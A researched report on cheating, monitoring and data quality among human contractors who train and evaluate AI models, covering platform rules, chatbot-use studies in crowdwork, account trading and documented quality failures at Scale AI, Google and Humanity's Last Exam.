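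An anonymous contractor describes a more serious case in Glassdoor's *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026). The contractor had been editing AI-generated text for Outlier, scored five out of five in a quality review and completed the screening for a more advanced project. Outlier then closed the account permanently. The notice listed four violations, including lip-syncing, which is a strange accusation against someone who edits text, though it may have referred to a video in the screening. A single unverified review doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the critics' point that contractors can't answer an accusation without seeing the evidence for it.

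Outlier's confidentiality rules make it harder to prepare a defence. Outlier forbids contractors to keep records or logs of project material outside its systems, so Dana couldn't save her drafts to prove that she wrote them. It also forbids them to monitor data or traffic on those systems. Read literally, that ban would cover the browser logs on which DiPLab and Reversing.Works based their audit. Contractors may not discuss a project outside approved channels, so it is hard to find out whether a flag was a mistake that affected many people. The Communications Workers of America wants data workers to be able to organise without fear of breaking confidentiality agreements.

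Platforms have made some concessions. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* reports that the company has quadrupled its support team and that a person takes over when its support chatbot can't resolve a problem. Scale has also tested a feature that lets contractors ask for more context about feedback on their tasks. Remotasks, Scale's older platform, promises in its *Community Guidelines* to give notice "when feasible" of changes that affect work or pay, but it reserves the right to act immediately over policy violations, including alleged cheating.

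An appeal can be quick when the disputed fact is easy to check, as with Mercor's ban on VPNs, services that hide where an internet connection comes from. Mercor has blocked sign-ins through VPNs since July 2026, with no individual exceptions. The ban also affects people who never meant to hide anything, because Apple turns on a similar feature, iCloud Private Relay, by default for many subscribers. When Mercor pauses a contract for this reason, the contractor can usually switch the feature off, run a network check and go back to work, but a contractor whom a reviewer suspects of using a chatbot has no comparable test.

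### The case for organising the work better

Honest people also produce bad data, and those who hold the third view think this is a larger problem than cheating and that much of the cheating has the same causes. A recording could prove that Dana wrote her whole rubric herself, but it wouldn't show that two graders would read "gives helpful advice" differently.

*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) states this view most clearly. Dias, an investigative journalist, found Brazilians checking facts for Meta through Appen, on subjects as complex as politics and the country's floods. They earned about ten US cents a post and had to check 40 posts an hour. Many turned to ChatGPT. Dias argues that the project became an "AI-powered production line" "precisely because of the poor working conditions", though a platform would call the workers' use of ChatGPT cheating.

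Higher pay doesn't remove the temptation to cheat if the time limit is too short. Suppose an Outlier task pays $10 and allows twenty minutes, or $30 an hour, and that, as contractors told DiPLab, overrunning halves the fee. A contractor who takes thirty minutes to do the task properly then earns $10 an hour, while one who pastes in a chatbot's answer after five minutes earns $120 an hour for as long as there are tasks to claim. Unpaid training and meetings further reduce the hourly rate for honest work. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal who counted those hours put the real rate on Outlier at around $4 an hour, and an American put it at less than $5.

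The Communications Workers of America survey suggests that rushed work and poor preparation are widespread. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union argues that workers' lack of control over their work lowers output and leads to "higher-risk AI systems". The survey can't establish that last claim, because it covered working conditions and didn't measure the data workers produced. The union also campaigns on those conditions, though workers are well placed to know when they are guessing.

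Silva traces the pressure to the clients, who push prices down, set tight deadlines and move contracts between suppliers. Google ended its contract with Appen a year after American workers on the project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, so the rise may not have been the reason, but other suppliers could easily conclude that it was. A platform that gives contractors more time has to charge more or earn less. Monitoring costs the platform less because much of the burden falls on contractors, who lose privacy and handle disputes unpaid.

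Platforms accept part of this argument. Scale AI's *Product Manager, Contributor Quality and Enablement*, another job advertisement, calls "identifying the right contributors" for each project the company's biggest business problem. It says better matching would give customers higher-quality data sooner and with less waste. A contractor's complaint in Glassdoor's *Steer Clear of This Platform* is consistent with poor matching. The reviewer had applied to Outlier as a specialist but got only generalist work, and the projects on offer were versions of one badly designed project with a long onboarding process. Scale AI's Oracle Program gives contractors with a consistently good record priority access to projects and more support. This rewards good work without recording anyone's screen, though the platform still needs a reliable way to judge quality.

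Weak selection is the hardest of these causes to establish. OpenAI's screening test, for example, did not raise agreement among its InstructGPT contractors. Low pay also explains cheating on expert projects poorly. An account that earns $100 an hour is worth more to a buyer than one that earns ten cents a post, so higher pay could attract more impostors as well as better lawyers. The third view is therefore most convincing about rushed, badly explained work at the lower end of the market. Even a well-organised platform would want to know who was doing the work on its best-paid projects.

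### The questions on which they part

Many people, including Silva and the American union, hold both the second and third views, but either can be right without the other. Monitoring could improve the data and still treat contractors unfairly, or it could be lawful and achieve nothing. Much of the dispute depends on seven questions.

1. How common is cheating? Scale warns applicants for its anti-fraud job that "fires happen weekly", but it gives no rate. Advertisements for European Outlier accounts show that a market exists without showing its size. In the rubric example, monitoring is worth paying for if one rubric in five is fake, but a waste of money if the figure is one in fifty.

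2. What causes bad data? One bad answer can have several causes. The Brazilian fact-checkers used a chatbot, but they also had 90 seconds a post, and it matters how many of them would have used it with five minutes and clear instructions.

3. Does detection work? A useful tool has to catch most cheats and rarely accuse honest people. Scale wanted its new manager to build ways of measuring both fraud and false positives, which suggests that the company did not yet know either rate well.

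4. How much damage does bad data do? A chatbot's answer may be as good as a tired contractor's. If a model trained on such answers turns out nearly as well, monitoring protects the client's money more than its model. But if many contractors use the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes, and taking a majority vote won't remove them.

5. What does monitoring do to the work? It may deter cheats and reassure clients. It may also drive away lawyers and doctors who have other ways to earn a living, or teach those who stay to keep the mouse moving when they ought to be reading.

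6. Who leaks? Protecting clients' secrets is a good reason to watch contractors if contractors are the main source of leaks. It is a weaker one if most leaks come from hackers or from the platforms' own mistakes, since every stored screenshot gives an intruder something more to steal.

7. What does the law allow? Scale and noyb disagree about whether Outlier's practices are legal in Europe, and Rijo reported at the end of October 2026 that no regulator had ruled. The answer may differ from tool to tool, because an advertising tracker, a face check and a screen recorder collect different things for different reasons.

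## How common chatbot answers and traded accounts are

Whether a chatbot-written answer counts as cheating depends on the project. Dana's task requires her to use the client's model, while Outlier bans outside tools by default. Platforms sometimes knowingly tolerate forbidden chatbot use. An article that the forum user Infrapink reposted quotes "Bob", who secretly used AI for his training tasks on Outlier and later got a leadership role there that included catching others who did the same. "Management vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning," he said.

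Published estimates rarely separate these cases. Most come from academic surveys and small online tasks, and they count anyone who used a chatbot, even if only for help with wording. Often nobody had told the participants to avoid chatbots. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn against equating chatbot use with cheating, and ask whether text written with a spellchecker is also "synthetic".

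### Two experiments from 2023

The earliest estimates come from people summarising medical research. Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense journal abstracts to about 100 words. The researchers collected 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after removing duplicates.

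The researchers couldn't see what else was on the workers' screens, so they inferred chatbot use from the text. They trained a classifier on summaries of the same abstracts, some written by people before ChatGPT existed and 320 written by ChatGPT. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries a probability above 50% of being machine-written (46%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 61%). When the researchers counted only summaries with a probability of at least 98%, 15 remained (33%, with an interval of 20% to 45%). They also checked the classifier against keystroke logs. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and at the 98% threshold the classifier labeled all five as human-written.

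The team chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so the result was probably higher than it would have been for typical crowdwork at the time.

The follow-up moved the task to Prolific, a site where academics recruit paid research participants. On 3 July 2023 the researchers collected summaries from 168 workers, or 161 according to the later journal version. Three ways of using the classifier's scores to estimate the share of summaries written with a chatbot gave 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%, with confidence intervals that together spanned about 26% to 43%.

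Later that month the researchers tested whether they could prevent chatbot use. They randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups, which differed in their instructions and in how hard it was to copy the abstract. Some workers got no request about chatbots. Others got an indirect request for the "best human generated responses possible" in their own words. The researchers told the rest not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that they would be monitored. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as a picture, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

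| Estimated chatbot use (95% interval) | Ordinary text | Text as a picture | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) |
| Indirect request | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) |
| Direct request | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) |

On average across the table, the direct request lowered estimated use by about six percentage points, blocking pasting lowered it by seven, and using the picture lowered it by nearly eight. The indirect request made only a two-point difference, which could be chance. About one worker in six still used a chatbot under the strictest combinations.

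The researchers also asked the workers afterwards whether they had used AI, and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. Among workers who saw ordinary text, the direct request cut admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate barely changed. The request may therefore have affected admissions more than actual AI use. But when pasting was also blocked, 9.1% of the workers who received the request admitted using AI, and groups of about 80 people are too small to settle whether the request mainly affected admissions.

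There is better evidence that workers under-report chatbot use. In the whole experiment, 31 workers left strong traces of it, such as finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, or pasting text with the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added. Only 11 of the 31 admitted using a chatbot.

However, workers who received the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's important keywords, according to the journal version, perhaps because they had become wary of reusing any of its phrases.

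### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

The choice of website can matter more than anything a researcher asks or blocks. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They accepted only people in the United States with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, such as copying a question and then pasting at least ten words from elsewhere.

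On this measure, 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group had used a chatbot. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may include people who weren't reading the questions and randomly ticked the box saying they had used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group, and none of the Prolific group, had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together or that one person was running several accounts.

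Xu and Malkin also asked 50 other Prolific participants not to use AI and detected no use, a more encouraging result than the one from 2023. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but the answers were often no better. Almost three in ten participants gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question, and about one in seven seem to have tampered with the script that recorded their typing.

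People seem more willing to admit to having used AI in surveys generally than in a particular survey. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants said they had used AI in the survey they had just finished. But in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants said they had used chatbots to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford's business school, the researchers questioned around 800 Prolific users and promised that admitting it would not affect their chances of joining later studies. The two results are compatible, because a third of people could have used a chatbot at some point even if fewer than a tenth do so in any one survey.

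*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for Prolific, from the pilot of a study. On a page with an open-ended question, 45% of participants copied or pasted something. Some of their answers plainly came from a chatbot, but a person may also copy a question to translate it or look up a word, so 45% is an upper limit on the chatbot use detectable from copying and pasting. In the main study, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, and 4.7% of participants still tried it.

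*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers, 44 had noticed answers written by chatbots, and only one of those 44 had explicitly allowed AI. These figures show how many researchers have encountered the problem but not how many workers are responsible, because a researcher with one suspicious answer counts the same as one with hundreds. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, though nobody had asked them not to.

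All these figures concern people who get help from a chatbot. An AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser on its own, could complete the whole survey while its owner does something else. Two preprints from 2026 disagree about how often this happens. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* gives the lower estimate.

That study recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk but at most 1% elsewhere. The agents it caught looked more like scripted bots than modern AI. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outside researchers can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

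*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Of the people who took the tests in person, 2.4% also failed. If people online are as careful as those tested in person, a 6% failure rate implies that roughly 4% of participants are agents. People are probably less careful online, with nobody else in the room, which would make the true share lower. Carelessness can't easily explain a 41% failure rate, though.

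### Contractors on AI-training platforms

The public evidence on people who train and evaluate AI models consists of individual cases rather than rates. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple contractors improving OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) says the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors. Dividing the dismissals by that number wouldn't give a rate of cheating, because it would leave out cheaters the agencies didn't catch and include anyone they wrongly accused.

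Some of Mercor's contractors have also used AI to rate the output of AI models, a spokeswoman said, according to a Futurism report citing the Wall Street Journal. Unlike text, a rating has no writing style that a reviewer could recognise as a chatbot's.

The article that Infrapink reposted also quotes "Alice", who uses ChatGPT for training tasks and tells it to avoid telltale signs such as too many dashes. She says "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. If she is right, platforms' records understate how common cheating is, but she has never been caught herself and has little way of knowing how many others have been.

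### Why experts may differ

Crowdwork figures are a poor guide to a project like Dana's, partly because the pay differs. The Mechanical Turk summaries paid about $15 an hour, while VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* puts Mercor's average at $90. A contractor on $90 an hour has more to lose from a ban. Unlike someone paid a fixed fee per task, a contractor paid by the hour also gains nothing from working faster unless she leaves the timer running or takes on other work.

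The workers are different too. In research that Scale AI commissioned, Oxford Economics (2025) found that 84% of the data annotators it surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree, about twice the share in the American workforce. Expertise makes it easier to do the task honestly, but experts may still use chatbots. In the 2023 experiment, workers who often used chatbots in daily life were almost 19 percentage points more likely to use one for the task. Many lawyers and programmers now use chatbots every day and may see little wrong with using them for annotation.

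Some expert tasks are also harder to do with a chatbot. Dana has to find a question that the client's model gets wrong, so she can't ask that model for the reference answer. But she could ask a rival model, and almost any model could draft a plausible rubric. The models of 2026 are far better at such work than the ones that summarised abstracts in 2023, which makes cheating more tempting and harder to notice.

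Most of the studies measured chatbot use where it carried no penalty. Contractors on expert platforms face identity checks and reviewers, and they can lose their accounts. This mostly suggests a lower rate among vetted experts, though better models and everyday habit could raise it. The best reason for caution is that the same survey produced rates ten times apart on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, so neither rate can safely be applied to a third platform.

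### Rented and sold accounts

Checking an expert's qualifications is little use if someone else is using the account. AlgorithmWatch investigated the trade in accounts by having reporters pose as an account owner and as a buyer. Sellers found customers through Facebook, and one of their WhatsApp groups, run from a Kenyan phone number, had about 1,000 members. Outlier came up most often, but traders also offered accounts on similar platforms and on Prolific, so the survey figures may include some of the same people.

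To create a European account, a seller needs a European's personal details. "Felix", who had a Kenyan number, asked a reporter using the name Bartolome for his Spanish address and phone number, then began the registration through a residential proxy. Platforms can recognise many commercial VPNs by their IP addresses, but traffic from a residential proxy appears to come from an ordinary home. The reporters stopped when Outlier texted Bartolome to ask for his photo ID. Felix claimed to get ten accounts a day this way.

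Buying an account proved harder. "Rehan" offered one that supposedly paid $35 an hour, with a proxy, for $70. After Bartolome paid, Rehan demanded $30 for another tool, and then another $50. Bartolome refused to pay the $50 and never received the account. Some advertisements are therefore scams, so counting advertisements would overstate how many accounts are actually traded.

Other owners keep their account and rent it out. A reporter posing as a Romanian called Tudor offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six Kenyans discussed the offer with him. One, Victor, said the Canadian owner of another account gave him half its earnings. A seventh person, from India, offered Tudor an Indian account for $25. Few people want Indian accounts because they pay so little.

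Differences in pay between countries explain most of this demand. Someone who works on an account that pays $35 an hour and keeps 40% earns $14, seven times the $2 that some Kenyan annotators earned for similar work. The owner gets the other $21 for lending their name. Someone who bought the account for $70, and actually received it, would recover the price in two hours. Demand also grows when a company stops using contractors in a country. Scale's Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, and experienced workers there lost a legitimate way to do this work. AlgorithmWatch suggests that this is why so many of the people offering to work were Kenyan.

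A traded account doesn't necessarily produce bad data. Victor offered to work in maths, chemistry and biology, and said that accounts get suspended because people submit poor work. He may be as good at the work as the person whose name is on the account. But at least one member of the WhatsApp group wasn't simply looking for work, and invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud.

Outlier didn't directly answer AlgorithmWatch's question about whether it could be sure who was doing the work. It said that every contractor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It seems to catch some of them. "Mugo", who said he managed a team in Kenya, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why. Scale's repeated face checks may have made renting accounts harder since then.

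### Figures that only the platforms hold

No public source measures how much of the work on AI-training platforms comes from a chatbot against the rules, or how many accounts are used by someone other than the registered contractor. There is also no public data on how these rates vary with pay, country or type of task. Platforms could publish some of the missing numbers. For example, Scale could report how often a repeated selfie fails to match, and Mercor could report how many hours it deducts for forbidden AI use. A low figure could still mean either that contractors are honest or that the checks are weak. The number of banned accounts also wouldn't show how many people were involved, because one person can have many accounts, as Mugo did with 40.

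A random audit would be more informative. A platform could pick 200 finished tasks at random and pay the contractors to explain their work on a live call. If a tenth couldn't explain it, the platform would know the rate to within about four percentage points, apart from interviewers' mistakes.

That precision would be enough to inform some decisions. In the rubric example, a $20 check that reduces fakes to one in fifty pays for itself only if more than about 9% of unchecked rubrics are fake. The plausible range for Xu and Malkin's Prolific group is 2% to 19%, which is too wide to show whether the check would pay for itself. That group was also answering a short survey about drones, not writing rubrics.

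## What caused the documented quality failures

Nobody outside the platforms knows how many contractors cheat, but several projects went badly enough to leave a public record. In principle, an investigator could distinguish the possible causes. If dishonest contractors were to blame, most of the bad work would come from a limited set of accounts and stop once those accounts were closed. If the instructions were to blame, careful contractors would make the same mistakes as careless ones. If time pressure was to blame, contractors would make fewer errors when given longer. The public record rarely includes such comparisons, so investigators often have to infer the cause from how the project was run.

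### Scale AI's Bulba Experts

Bulba Experts was a Scale AI programme that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. published an account of it based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors, which Landymore retells in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors submitted large amounts of what the documents call "spam", defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". "Thought processes" probably refers to the explanations that contractors had to write for their answers.

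This definition covers several kinds of failure. Someone who submits gibberish is taking money for nothing. Someone who submits incorrect information may be doing the same, or may be honest but not know enough to do the task. A contractor who asks ChatGPT to write an explanation may still have made the underlying judgement themselves. Landymore doesn't give an exact count of spam, and even with one we couldn't tell how many contractors were dishonest.

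The evidence of poor selection is more direct. Google's work often called for advanced degrees, but a former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contractors' work, said nobody verified the degrees. "They just hired everybody who could breathe," a former contributor told Inc. The queue manager also said the team that assigned contractors to projects once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's group, which didn't have enough staff to track them down.

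Some contractors were plainly dishonest, since they used a VPN to return after Scale caught them. But Scale also made dishonesty profitable, because it still paid many spammers. In the earlier example of a $10 task, someone who submits nonsense every five minutes claims $120 an hour. Even if Scale refuses to pay for two-thirds of the work, the spammer earns $40, more than the $30 an honest contractor can make. A ban does little to reduce these earnings if the spammer can return the next day.

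Low pay is a weaker explanation for the failures. Landymore calls Scale's workforce "egregiously underpaid" and suggests that such conditions don't produce good work, but the former contributor said that "people made so much money" on the programme. Both could be true, since a rate that is poor in Texas may be generous in Nairobi. Landymore doesn't report the programme's pay rates, time limits or instructions, so any of them could have contributed.

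Scale's countermeasures didn't address the selection problem. Memos and guidelines told managers to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes honest, qualified people in those countries, while spammers there can get around it with a VPN. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. Neither measure would have revealed whether a contractor had the degree that Google was paying for.

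Scale's spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents do show that Scale had safeguards, but that doesn't prove the safeguards worked. Landymore doesn't establish how much spam reached Google. Landymore wonders whether the spam might explain the mistakes in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, but offers no evidence.

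### Suspicion and permitted ChatGPT use

Other Scale files show why managers' labels are weak evidence of cheating. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider read thousands of pages in 85 documents that anyone with the link could open. Some of Scale's files labelled workers as cheating, and others listed people who had been "mistakenly banned". The labels record what managers believed at the time, and an outsider can't tell whether the managers were right without seeing the submitted work, the instructions and the contractor's answer to the accusation.

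Some contractors used a chatbot because their assignment called for it. Internal documents show that they were assigned to improve the answers of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, using ChatGPT. Google and Scale denied that ChatGPT was used to train Bard. The documents don't settle the matter, because they describe the contractors' work but not what Google did with it. A contractor who compared the two chatbots' answers and noted that Bard's had left out a date would be making an ordinary product comparison. But if the contractor rewrote Bard's answer to resemble ChatGPT's and Google trained on the result, ChatGPT would have influenced Bard indirectly, even if the contractor hadn't copied any sentences.

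This also makes the Bulba documents harder to interpret. If any Bulba contractors had similar instructions, a detector might have flagged text that followed them. Landymore doesn't say which tasks allowed ChatGPT.

Contractors also sometimes couldn't tell where an answer came from, because nobody told them. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes a rater who was given an answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google said that it didn't train Bard on data from ChatGPT or from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The answer might have come from a deliberate comparison with a rival, or someone earlier in the process might have pasted in ChatGPT's text.

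### Google's raters and their deadlines

Time pressure is much better documented among Google's raters, who judge its AI answers and search results. Six of them told Bloomberg's Alba in 2023 that they had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without any particular expertise, for as little as $14 an hour. Documents shown to Bloomberg contained convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes.

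The instructions also told raters to tolerate some mistakes. Raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One example answer, to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?", dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called this a minor error in context, so a rater could have followed the rules and still given the answer a good score.

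Google replied that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone and presentation. That is a fair point, since someone judging only politeness doesn't need to check a dose. But if the workers didn't understand which qualities they were supposed to judge, the instructions had failed. Google also disputed a claim by Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by the outsourcing firm Appen, that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Stackhouse had written to Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

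Two years later, raters at another supplier, GlobalLogic, made the same complaint. The Guardian spoke to ten people who trained Google's AI, and Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that they faced "tighter and tighter deadlines". GlobalLogic paid its raters $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. One rater said she was pushed to work faster while editing material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone reading it in their car just after being diagnosed.

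The pressure seems to come partly from competition between suppliers. In the Communications Workers of America report, a worker for Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled a meeting with the man in charge of all rating projects for Google. He told them, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job," because they had not yet won the project. A supplier bidding for the work has a strong reason to promise Google speed, even though Google maintains that its suppliers, as the employers, set the working conditions.

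Google's own rules also affected which answers raters judged. According to the union, Google used to encourage raters working on Gemini to pass specialised answers to someone else if they lacked "critical expertise". In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training could then approve the grammar and structure of an answer about chemotherapy. If the client treats that as a judgement of the whole answer, the rating is unreliable even though the rater was honest.

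The deadlines are well established, because Bloomberg saw them in writing, but it is unclear how many errors they caused. The sixteen raters in the two investigations had chosen to speak to reporters, and neither investigation compared hurried ratings with unhurried ones. Google could make that comparison cheaply by giving the same 500 answers to two groups of raters, allowing one group three minutes per answer and the other ten, and having specialists check both sets of ratings.

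Google has told reporters that these ratings mainly help it measure how well its models work and don't directly change them. If so, a careless rating is unlikely to have put a particular mistake into Gemini, though it could have kept Google from noticing one.

### Surveys of pay, training and unpaid time

The Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers, conducted from April to July 2025, gives the most detailed account of such conditions in the United States. Respondents worked for 28 companies, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, and the researchers interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The researchers tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to see it and answer.

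| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| Received no pay for tests to qualify for work | 53% |
| Received no pay for training | 26% |
| Considered their training ineffective | 36% |
| Spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Received pay when no tasks were available | 30% |
| Had been suspended at some point | 31% |

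Unpaid time can turn an acceptable wage into a poor one. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours, or $435 a week. Someone with those earnings who also waits eight hours a week without pay earns less than $12 an hour, before counting unpaid training. Independent contractors had a higher median wage of about $21 an hour, but 56% of them trained without pay.

Some payment rules penalise careful work. A TELUS worker described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. If she took ten minutes, she was paid for five. On a long video, she could keep her full hourly rate only by guessing about most of it. A former Outlier worker said that on some projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

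The same worker described an adversarial project in which contractors had two hours to make a model fail and lost the whole fee if they didn't. A contractor who is still trying after an hour and fifty minutes has a strong reason to classify a reasonable answer as a failure. They may not be lying, because many answers are neither clearly good nor clearly failures, and the risk of losing the fee makes it easy to see a flaw. A client that wants honest reports of the model succeeding would have to pay contractors for those reports as well.

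Poor instructions also caused problems. A worker at GlobalLogic had almost no training but was expected to reach 97% accuracy, using documents that didn't cover many of the answers she had to rate. A fact checker in Florida said that instructions often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. That is one person's guess, but workers who watch the rules change in the middle of a project can see a problem that their managers may prefer to blame on them.

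The survey's headline figure on poor training, 87%, suggests a more constant problem than the detailed results show. In those results, 20% said that several times a day they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and 26% said several times a week, while 37% said only that it happened at least once a month. These add up to 83%, not 87%, and a few of the report's other figures are also inconsistent. For example, independent contractors make up 23% of the sample in one place and 19% in another.

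These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings. The greater limitation is that about four in five respondents were employees, many of them rating search results or chatbot answers for Google, so we can learn little from them about the experience of a lawyer paid $150 an hour.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European study in which researchers posted a short questionnaire as a paid microtask on several platforms and received more than 5,000 responses. This method is less likely to attract only people with complaints, though it misses those who have stopped looking for tasks. Many respondents were highly educated, often migrants or people with caring responsibilities. Lack of education is therefore a poor general explanation for bad data, even in low-paid microtask work.

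### Meta's doubts about Scale

A platform that hires educated people can still assign work to the wrong ones. In August 2025, two months after Meta's deal with Scale, TechCrunch reported that researchers at TBD Labs, the Meta unit that was trying to build superintelligence, considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI*, Villpress' repost of the article, attributes this to several people with knowledge of the unit. Meta's spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems. Surge and Mercor declined to comment.

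TechCrunch attributes the quality problems to how Scale recruited workers. Scale built its business on a large, cheap workforce for simple labelling and added specialists later, while its rivals Surge and Mercor recruited highly paid people from the start. This explanation is plausible and fits what the former queue manager said about Bulba. But TechCrunch doesn't say which datasets the researchers disliked or what was wrong with them. Some of the researchers had come from OpenAI and may just have preferred suppliers they already knew. Meta's use of Surge and Mercor is also weak evidence by itself, because Meta had worked with both before TBD Labs existed and AI developers commonly use several suppliers.

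In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Casilli argues that Scale's expert programmes hired in bulk without proper vetting and deliberately mismatched workers with tasks to justify low pay. He cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified people recruited as "AI tutors" had sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. In his view, the qualified recruits were there to impress investors.

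Whatever Scale's motive was, the idle experts could mislead clients. A client that hears a platform has 5,000 chemists might assume that chemists are answering its chemistry questions, although most of them have never received a task. Something similar may happen at Mindrift, another platform. Workers there told the Pulitzer Center that they waited weeks or months after joining without any tasks, and one said she mostly saw the same few names getting work. Meanwhile, the company celebrated reaching 10,000 members. Mindrift said that the supply of tasks fluctuates and that it activates some people only when suitable projects arrive.

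That plausibly explains some of the waiting, since a platform needs specialists on hand before a client asks for them. It wouldn't explain why a specialist gets general work. A biologist with a PhD told the American union that her employer had sought experts in particular areas of biology and then, with one exception, gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

Scale may have left the chemists idle to save money, as Casilli argues, or because it was bad at scheduling. The evidence fits both explanations. To tell which is right, an investigator would need Scale's records of who was available for each task, who received it and what each person cost.

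### Humanity's Last Exam

The clearest evidence about cause comes from Humanity's Last Exam, an extremely difficult academic test for AI models, because its organisers published both the questions and the rules for writing them. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the test in January 2025. According to the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), question writers competed for a prize pool of $500,000, and a question was eligible only if it stumped leading models. Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

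Later in 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. Phan and colleagues give lower figures, putting the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The figures may differ partly because they measure different things, since an answer can be misleading without being wrong, and experts can disagree about a correct answer.

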